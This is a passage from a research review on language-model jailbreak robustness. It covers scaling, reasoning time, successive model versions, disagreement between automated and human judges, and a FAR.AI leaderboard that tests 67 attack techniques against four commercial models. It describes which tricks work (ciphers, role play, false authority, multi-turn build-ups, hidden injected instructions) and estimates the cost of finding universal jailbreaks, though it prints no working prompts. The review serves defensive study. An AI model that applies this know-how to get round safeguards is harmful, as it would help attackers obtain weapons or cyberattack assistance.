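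However, the lines for larger models were higher on the chart, which could eventually matter more than the slopes. In the invented example below, both models have a slope of 0.5.

| Model | Defence compute | Attack compute for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 |
| Small | 4 | 2 |
| Large | 16 | 32 |
| Large | 64 | 64 |

Within either model, quadrupling the compute used for defence only doubles the compute needed for an attack, so attackers have the advantage at both sizes. But moving from the first row to the third multiplies defence compute by 16 and attack compute by 32, a slope of log 32 / log 16 = 1.25. If this pattern continued as models grew, the compute needed for attack would grow faster than the compute used for defence.

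Howe and colleagues make this argument for a long-run defender advantage conditionally. It extrapolates from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters and from a single well-known attack that the defender trained against. Some of the increase in the compute needed for an attack also comes from running a larger model, not from greater resistance. An attacker who uses someone else's chat service pays by the message, and finding a prompt to copy from a forum takes almost no effort.

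### Scale in computer vision

Image researchers studied scale earlier and had more encouraging results. Howe and colleagues cite work from 2019 onwards in which more unlabelled training images, and deeper or wider networks, improved robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under tiny adversarial changes to the images rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. But the paper also found that extra compute improved performance less in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

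Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 74%. Their scaling laws predicted that accuracy on altered pictures would rise slowly and then level off near 90%, although accuracy on unaltered pictures is close to 100%. The test itself may account for part of the remaining gap, because some of the altered pictures fool people too.

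Scale seems to help more against changes to pictures that take little effort to make. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models against attacks including random changes, overlaid geometric patterns, everyday corruptions and artistic styles. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, a little over four tenfold steps, which corresponds to a drop of about 13 points across the whole range.

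These slopes are not purely effects of scale. Models with more training data also tended to have more parameters (a correlation of 0.59), and the 36 models differed in design and training method. The largest DINOv2 model was the most robust, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage partly to its carefully selected training set. Saxena and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from size within two families of vision-language models, though they tested a much narrower range of sizes.

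Adversarial training on easily made changes to images had limits similar to those Howe and colleagues found with text. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an older network, ResNet50, on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. It learned to cope with patterns of other shapes but not with unfamiliar colours. People averaged more than 93% on a simple test with ten possible answers, even when one of the most damaging patterns heavily covered the picture.

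### More time to think

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more or less. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra thinking helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

Longer thinking helped most when the right behaviour was unambiguous. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker used that text to try to make the model answer 42 or add 1 to the correct result. More elaborate attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate of a given attack usually fell towards zero as thinking time grew. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.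 Very short thinking sometimes protected the model too, apparently because the model could not work out what the attacker wanted.

Old jailbreaks also became less effective. The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks from papers and social media, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with thinking time. This is good evidence that more thinking time helps against static attacks, meaning attacks fixed in advance.

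An adaptive attack, however, soon succeeded no matter how long o1 thought. In this attack, another AI model kept rewriting a harmful request in response to o1's answers. It often succeeded by removing the harmful intent and asking for general information on the same subject. The automatic grader could count an answer to such a request as a success even if the answer broke none of OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues blame this mismatch between the grader and the rules, so the test cannot show how well thinking protects against an adaptive attacker with a clearly harmful goal.

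Human attackers provide a better test of that. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

| Level of thinking | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
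| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest level of thinking time, finding a new jailbreak took about twice as much work, and reused jailbreaks succeeded about half as often. These gains are useful but much smaller than those on arithmetic. Reused jailbreaks worked about equally often at the top three levels, so most of the benefit against them came from the first increases in thinking time.

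At a given setting, attacks usually succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to attack.

### What open models add

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions hidden in a document to ignoring about 75%. It also became better at protecting a secret in its own instructions.

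Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed with longer reasoning, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle. In the hidden-instruction test, by contrast, the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions, so longer reasoning gave it more chance to identify and apply that rule. OpenAI's results show a similar contrast between clear and ambiguous tasks. Longer reasoning may therefore not help much with a cipher unless the model recognises the decoded request as one it should refuse.

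Wu and colleagues' main objection concerns reasoning that users can see. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the attacker's instruction, the secret or harmful content. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to under 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The measure makes a decline almost inevitable, because later reasoning cannot erase what the model has already written. These failures are serious if the reasoning contains a secret or dangerous instructions, but less so if the model mentions a hidden instruction and then ignores it.

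*RAPO* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B spent a larger share of its reasoning on safety when it refused than when a jailbreak succeeded. That share shrank as the attacks became more complex. This correlation does not prove that safety reasoning causes refusal, since a model already inclined to refuse would probably write more about safety.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) covers reasoning models that accept images. Attacks succeeded up to 64.3% of the time, and shortening the reasoning did little to prevent unsafe answers. Steering the first few reasoning steps towards safety worked much better. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), it remains unclear whether longer thinking helps models resist manipulation.

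### Thinking about altered pictures

Thinking helped o1 less with attacked images. The attacks used photographs with computed changes designed to fool Google's Bard. Their success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images started at 46% and was still 39% at the longest thinking time shown, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They propose that thinking helps only if a model can already make sense of the attacked picture, which depends on having seen something similar in training.

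The test used three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model chose from 30 labels for the same Bard photographs, either directly or after reasoning in writing.

| Adversarial training | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Vision encoder only, light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Encoder and later training, heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains are statistically significant in their test, but with just 200 pictures, the differences between the three gains could easily be due to chance. Larger models without adversarial training did no better. On a harder version with 1,000 labels, reasoning improved accuracy by 0.5 points for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and by 5 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

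Results from InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model designed for long reasoning, support their proposal more directly. Thousands of tokens of thinking made the model significantly more robust only after the researchers had trained its vision encoder on attacked pictures. If this holds more widely, developers cannot substitute thinking time for adversarial training. The attacks were computed changes to the pictures, though, so the results may not apply to a rotated photograph or a handwritten label.

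### From small classifiers to chat models

The classifier results apply most directly to safety classifiers, which make the same kind of either-or decision. A chat model's task is harder, and attackers have more ways to disguise a request to it. The strings that Howe and colleagues added did not require decoding, so their results do not cover ciphers, which a larger model may be better able to decode.

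Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested chat models with both old tricks and computed strings. They sent 200 harmful requests to three sizes of Qwen2.5, with up to ten tries per request. The template attack used disguises drawn at random from eight known ones, including role play and Base64. In the rewriting attack, another model revised the request after each failure.

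| Qwen2.5 chat model | Computed strings (GCG) | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The larger models were somewhat more resistant to computed strings but hardly more resistant to the attacks that needed less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much compute an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. This rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for computed strings and 2.8-fold for templates. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the 20-fold rise comes from each step needing more compute. A small language model judged the replies, which may have inflated all the success rates.

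Training made a larger difference than size did. Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, is available in versions from each stage of its training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. Qwen3-4B has a version with extra safety training, which lowered the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75%, but that of templates only from 86% to 83%. Computed strings succeeded more often on that version, at 67% instead of 36%.

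Earlier studies of chat models also had mixed results on whether larger models resist attacks better. In one study in Canale's review, jailbreak resistance had no relation to size between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In another, larger safety-trained models were harder for people to attack. In a third, larger models were easier to jailbreak with long lists of examples.

Even a clean trend in small models could be misleading. Canale proves that if the amount of training needed for defence is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast it will grow in large ones. Suppose a model of size N needs N^0.5 units of training against one weakness and 0.001 × N^1.5 against another. At sizes 10 and 100 the totals are 3.2 and 11, and a power law through those two points predicts about 130 at size 10,000. The actual total is 1,100, because the second weakness, which needed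 little training in the small models, now accounts for most of the total.

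## The same tests repeated on successive versions of a model

Comparing successive versions of a released model can show whether attacks that used to work still do, but not which of the developer's changes mattered. The simplest design keeps the attacks the same and changes only the model. Outside red teams have compared releases such as Grok 4.3 and 4.5, and developers publish figures for each release, but academic studies usually give enough detail for readers to check the results.

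Of four academic studies published in 2026, two found that newer models resist jailbreaks better overall, one found no consistent improvement, and one found that two model families got worse while two got better.

### Versions that lose accuracy as well as robustness

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with three generations of Llama and four of Qwen. In one set of tests, the models classified short texts, for example by deciding whether a film review was positive. The instructions or questions contained changes such as misspellings and substituted words, which other language models had generated in advance so that every version faced the same ones. A second set used three automated jailbreak methods. In a third, the models had to choose between a correct answer and an invented one.

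For the classification tests, the study reports accuracy with and without the alterations, and also the relative loss:

performance drop rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

The table shows how three versions of GPT-3.5 did on film reviews when the instructions were altered.

| GPT-3.5 version | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Points lost | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
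| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 31.8 | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 15.1 | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 31.2 | 42% |

The November version looks the most robust by points lost and the least robust by drop rate, but neither figure is much use because it got only 18.9% of the reviews right on clean text. Guessing would get about half right, so some other fault probably explains the score. Liu and colleagues found that this version's outputs often didn't follow the required answer format.

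A similar problem affects GPT-4. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on clean text fell from 85.9% in the January 2024 version to 68.5% in the April version. Attacks that altered the instructions lowered accuracy only slightly, to 85.0% for the January version and 65.2% for the April version.

The November version of GPT-3.5 was the worst at classification but the best at refusing harmful requests under attack. The latest GPT-4o version also resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors on most measures, but did not improve at classification. Liu and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the two. To test this, they trained the small model Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 safety examples. It became more resistant to all three jailbreak methods but did worse on three of the five classification tasks. This shows that safety training can worsen classification in one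 small model, but does not establish that the same thing happened in GPT-3.5.

Among the open models, the latest 32-billion-parameter Qwen refused more plain harmful requests than earlier versions did, but fewer disguised ones. The Llama results are harder to trust. The original Llama, which Meta released without safety training, scored close to 100% for rejecting plain harmful requests, probably because its replies were too poor for the judge to call harmful. A high score in that family therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model refused anything.

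The researchers also repeated the classification tests every week from January 2024. GPT-3.5's results shifted in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June version to the January one. The model did better on some tasks and worse on others. GPT-4, which had no such switch, barely changed. The switch would have given any company that had built a product on the general name a model with different weaknesses, even if the company had changed nothing.

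### Gains that only some newer models share

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a clearer improvement. They tried 13 jailbreak methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench. An automatic judge scored the replies, and people settled cases where a second judge disagreed. The table gives attack success rates for the five methods closest to low-effort perturbations, and the average for all 13. The researchers treat the first four models as the older group.

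| Model | Odd spellings | Reversed text | Translation | Cipher | Request as code | All 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.5% | 62.0% | 68.5% | 9.5% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 20.5% | 57.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0% | 49.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 58.0% | 56.6% |
| o1-mini | 3.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 33.0% | 16.8% |
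| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.0% | 80.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 26.5% | 51.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0% | 73.5% | 28.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 61.8% |

The average over all methods fell from about 55% in the older group to 37% in the newer one, but o1-mini, Claude and Gemini account for most of the drop. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5, and Qwen3-235B did much worse than Qwen2.5-Max, an earlier model from the same company.

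The results also differ by trick. Translation worked less often on every newer model than on any older one. Ciphers worked about as often on the newer group as on the older (27% against 28%), and reversed text worked slightly more often (43% against 39%). GPT-3.5 has one of the lowest success rates for ciphers in the table, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This may be because GPT-3.5 could not follow the cipher, but the study did not check that with harmless requests.

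The low success rates for odd spellings need a caveat, because the attack depends on repeated tries. On Llama 3 it used about 29,000 tokens per request, enough for far fewer than the 10,000 tries that Hughes and colleagues allowed. More elaborate methods still often work against the best models. One that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude and 68.5% of those to o1-mini. Another, which builds up to the request over several turns, succeeded on 53% of requests to o1-mini.

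*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that attacks generally succeed less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family. The study combined 60 harmful questions with 11 published jailbreak methods, including encrypted requests and requests rewritten as code, and tested the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. Some small models also had low success rates because they could not follow the more complicated instructions.

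Their judge is stricter than most. It considers only the parts of a reply relevant to the original question, and counts a success only if those parts answer it completely. Several methods did much worse under this rule than in the papers that introduced them, because they reworded the request so heavily that the model answered a different, milder question.

### How two judges can reverse a trend

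*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found that some model families got worse. For the study, 26 professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half combining text with an image. Each image prompt had a text-only equivalent. The researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to their successors, and collected 82,256 harm ratings from human judges. The table gives the attack success rates from the study's appendix.

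| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The paper's main text and appendix give different rates for some of the older models. The main text puts GPT-4o's text-only rate at 4.3% and GPT-5's at 26.2%, a sixfold increase, but describes the change as a 4% decrease. That description fits only the appendix, where the rate falls by four percentage points, from 30% to 26%. The appendix is probably right, because its overall figure of 19% for GPT-4o agrees with the counts of individual ratings, which would be impossible if both rates in the main text were correct.

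Raters used a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), and the published success rates roughly match the share of ratings at 2 ("mildly harmful") or above. Whether the success rate rises or falls from GPT-4o to GPT-5 depends on which ratings count as successful attacks. If ratings of 2 or above count, the rate rises from 19.2% (2,281 of 11,852 ratings) for GPT-4o to 26.6% (2,318 of 8,712) for GPT-5. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, it falls from 9.4% (1,117 ratings) to 5.5% (477).

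| Lowest rating that counts as success | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, mildly harmful | 19.2% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| 3, moderately harmful | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| 4, very harmful | 9.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 5, extremely harmful | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

GPT got worse by the lenient judge's scores and better by the strict judge's, though both scored the same replies. Claude's rise is more consistent. It shrinks as the cut-off goes up, but becomes a fall only when the cut-off is the highest rating.

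### Fewer blanket refusals

A change in how the models decline requests probably explains much of the GPT result. In 63% of the ratings of GPT-4o, the rater marked the reply as a stock refusal, such as "I can't help with that". For GPT-5 the share was 0.4%, and Claude's fell from 13% to about 1%. A stock refusal always scores 1, but a cautious rater may give a 2 to a reply that discusses the subject and leaves out the dangerous part. GPT-5 gave many more replies than GPT-4o that raters found mildly harmful, and fewer that they found very or extremely harmful.

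In tests by Ford and colleagues, GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than either version of Claude, and most of Claude's harmless replies engaged with the prompt in some way. These results do not support their explanation that Claude's low harm scores were due to high refusal rates.

The raters changed too. Seventeen people rated the first four models and 12 rated the successors. The statistical analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both generations. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2, the cutoff between failure and success in the published rates. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.94 for GPT-4o, presumably because stock refusals are easy to rate, and 0.28 for GPT-5.

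If the second group was slightly more willing to give a 2, that would have raised the rates of all four newer models. This cannot explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, but it could explain part of the rise for GPT and Claude, whose replies were more often borderline. The researchers could have measured the effect by asking the second group to rate some of the old replies.

The results also give little information about any single trick. The largest group, 254 prompts, used role play, and only 66 prompts added noise or distractions such as scrambled spelling. The estimated success rate across all eight models was 32% for role play and 13% for noise and distractions, but the study does not show how either rate changed between versions.

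### Automatic judges disagree even more

To test their judge, JailMeter, Huang and colleagues collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contained no stock refusal, and had people label them. Only 73 of the replies, or 22%, fully answered the harmful question. The researchers then gave the same replies to judges from earlier studies. The published accuracy figures imply that the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar counted about 92% of the replies as successful attacks. A judge from HarmBench counted about 34%, one called StrongREJECT about 8%, and one built on Meta's Llama Guard none. JailMeter's own rate was close to the human one, partly because the same team wrote the rule that the human labellers applied.

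Such differences would distort a trend less if each judge erred equally for every version, but newer models write differently. A judge that treats any on-topic reply as a success will penalise a model that gives careful explanations instead of refusing. The judge can also change. StrongREJECT runs on a general language model, and when Huang and colleagues switched that model to GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT identified none of the real successes. Researchers who updated the judge and the tested model together could conclude that an old attack had stopped working even if the new version was just as vulnerable.

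JailMeter's trend has a related weakness. The paper compared 12 models using a smaller, cheaper version of its judge, trained on replies from Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini. This version agreed with the human labels on 95% of GPT-4o mini's replies, but the paper has no such check on replies from the newest models.

### Old prompts and freshly made ones

Results also disagree because some researchers reuse old prompts while others run the attack again on each version. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, but each fails on a different, random half of all jailbreak prompts. A researcher collects 100 prompts that work on the first model and tries them on the second, where about 50 work. The success rate appears to have halved, even though finding 100 new prompts that work on the second model would take no more effort than it took on the first.

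The fall in JailMeter may partly come from this effect. JailMeter prepared its 660 attacks with the help of Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini and then replayed them on all the other models, so they suit those older models best. The fall is good evidence that old inputs stop working, but weaker evidence that the methods behind them do. Many of the methods tested by Xu and colleagues revise their prompts in response to the target, as do the three jailbreak methods in the study by Liu and colleagues. A fall in those tests is therefore better evidence about the mechanism.

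Xu and colleagues also measured how well prompts carry over from one model to another. Prompts with odd spellings worked on average 42% as often on new targets as on the models they were made for. The figure was 95% for translated requests, which nobody had tuned to a particular model. It was only 14% for ciphers, which were not tuned either. The targets included models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which may have been unable to decode the ciphers.

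### Whether newer models had already seen the test

HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so developers could have trained later models on its requests, deliberately or by accident. To check for this, Xu and colleagues wrote new harmful requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench's. They report that newer models beat older ones by 40.2 points on HarmBench and by 36.0 points on the new requests, and conclude that the gains are mostly real.

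Those figures compare only two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, with the two strongest newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all nine models tested on both sets of requests, the newer group's average advantage is about 15 points on HarmBench and only 6 on the fresh requests. The advantage shrinks partly because the older models resisted the fresh requests somewhat better than those in HarmBench. The rest of the drop comes mainly from o1-mini and Qwen2.5-Max, which resisted the fresh requests worse. One attack never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on HarmBench but succeeded on 74% of the fresh requests, and another went from 0% to 66%. Jumps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's average hardly changed, so it shows no such sign of contamination.

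In a second check, the researchers trained the two older models on HarmBench to see how much exposure could help. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench, from 60.0% to 32.1%, and by 26.1 points on the fresh requests. The strongest newer models did better still, at 19.8% on HarmBench, so exposure alone could produce over two-thirds of the 40-point gap. The similar drop on fresh requests suggests that the models learned to refuse more generally rather than just memorising the test. If so, training on a public benchmark is a crude form of safety training, and some of the robustness it brings is genuine.

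This second check calls for caution for two reasons. The success rates listed for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for the trained Qwen model on the fresh requests. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly on different requests, so one column is probably a copying error, which would also affect the averages. The check also included no harmless requests, so the trained models may simply have started refusing too much.

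### How new the newer models are

Models labeled "older" and "newer" can differ in more than age. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B counts as older and o1-mini as newer, although both came out in 2024. Three of the four older models are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while most of the newer ones are large commercial systems, some with their own filters. Part of the gap between the groups may come from size or filtering. In the study by Ford and colleagues, Pixtral Large came out within months of Pixtral 12B and is much larger, so the difference between them is more one of size than of generation.

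Publication also takes time. Liu and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2025, and it appeared in March 2026. By then, the newest GPT model it tested, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, was about 16 months old. The newest models in the studies by Ford and by Xu date from 2025. Franco's very low success rates on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 suggest that Anthropic's models have since become much harder to jailbreak with old tricks. But Franco used different requests and a different judging rule, so those rates do not continue any of the earlier series.

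## Outside red-team tests of released models

Outside red teams, which attack models they didn't help build, can publish results within weeks of a model's release, much sooner than most academic studies. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported testing four leading commercial models with the same attacks. Dozens of universal jailbreaks worked on two of the models, and none worked on the other two.

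### How FAR.AI built its attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums.

| Kind of technique | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority |
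| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into a picture |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply |

Every attack had one core strategy, to which the researchers could add augmentations, a follow-up and at most one transformation, because models often cannot parse the result of two. More than 100 million attacks were possible. The researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together from techniques that tend to work.

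The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half openly stated a harmful purpose, and the rest were technical questions with no stated purpose, on subjects with little legitimate use. The researchers drafted the requests with a copy of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro that they had already jailbroken.

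To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

A reply counted as a success only if automatic judges found it compliant, relevant and reasonably complete. The researchers checked the judges against 600 replies labelled by people. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

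Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judges missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely pass. At the 33% miss rate in biology, it would score about 67% and fail. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since some biological jailbreaks did pass on an earlier model, but the counts are probably still too low, especially in biology.

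### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The techniques mattered more than repeated attempts. When the researchers made each request ten times without any technique, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once and none of the openly harmful ones. The other three models answered two requests between them.

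Experience also made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the expert's and random attacks tended to succeed most often on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. The expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently without finding new kinds of weakness.

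The previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. The split therefore follows the developer more closely than the release date. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) also placed Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products, so it gains if customers worry about AI models, but that would not explain why it agrees with a nonprofit about which models are weak.

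### What the prices mean

Each headline cost is an average, the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that calculation, FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini. The averages apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

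Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok would cost an estimated $102 to $206 in the four domains where random search found any. For Gemini, the range is $307 to $581.

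The two methods rank the models in the same order but can disagree about domains. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The second method puts that cost at $206, the highest of the four domains. The post also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this. A jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and none worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in biology.

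FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least about $14,200. This estimate is based on finding none in 1,000 random draws. If 0.3% of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 1 in 333 of these attacks would work, and they calculate the minimum cost of a search from that rate. The minimum is the same for Claude, GPT and biological attacks on Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to tell which model is hardest to break. It also applies only to random search through FAR.AI's own collection, and someone with a better method might spend much less.

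### Protection in one domain but not another

Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, although it found some for Grok and Gemini in every other domain. All four providers also blocked most plain biological requests before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often they blocked requests this way in each domain, averaged over the two kinds of request.

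| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Grok and Gemini resisted attacks in one domain but not in the others. Model size cannot explain this difference, because a model has the same number of parameters in every domain. Domain-specific protection is a better explanation, though the judges' misses in biology may account for part of the difference. Defences other than blocking requests at the start also worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked almost no chemical requests at that stage, yet none of the 1,500 attacks became a universal jailbreak in that domain.

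Grok's two versions show a similar pattern. The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. A repair aimed at biology explains this better than greater capability, which should have improved safety in more than one domain, but the test does not show what the developer changed.

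Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This matches the UK AI Security Institute's view that effort matters more than capability. But Timm's team had no access to the developers' systems or budgets, so they inferred the cause from public descriptions of the defences.

### Whether exact old prompts still work

The FAR.AI team rewrote most of the published techniques instead of copying them. They expected the exact public prompts to do worse, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works in a new prompt. Rewritten versions of public techniques worked on both Grok and Gemini, which supports the claim that the mechanism carries over. The team did not test the original prompts alongside the new ones, so it remains an assumption that the originals would have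 done worse.

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Encodings compared with role play

The leaderboard report gives no separate success rate for the 17 transformations. Every attack also had a core strategy, so the researchers never tested an encoding or a picture of text alone. They estimated how much each technique added by comparing random attacks with and without it, but the published charts identify techniques only by number, and the report withholds details that could help attackers. The charts show that some techniques added nothing or even lowered the success rate, and that the expert left these out, but they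 don't show whether encodings were among them.

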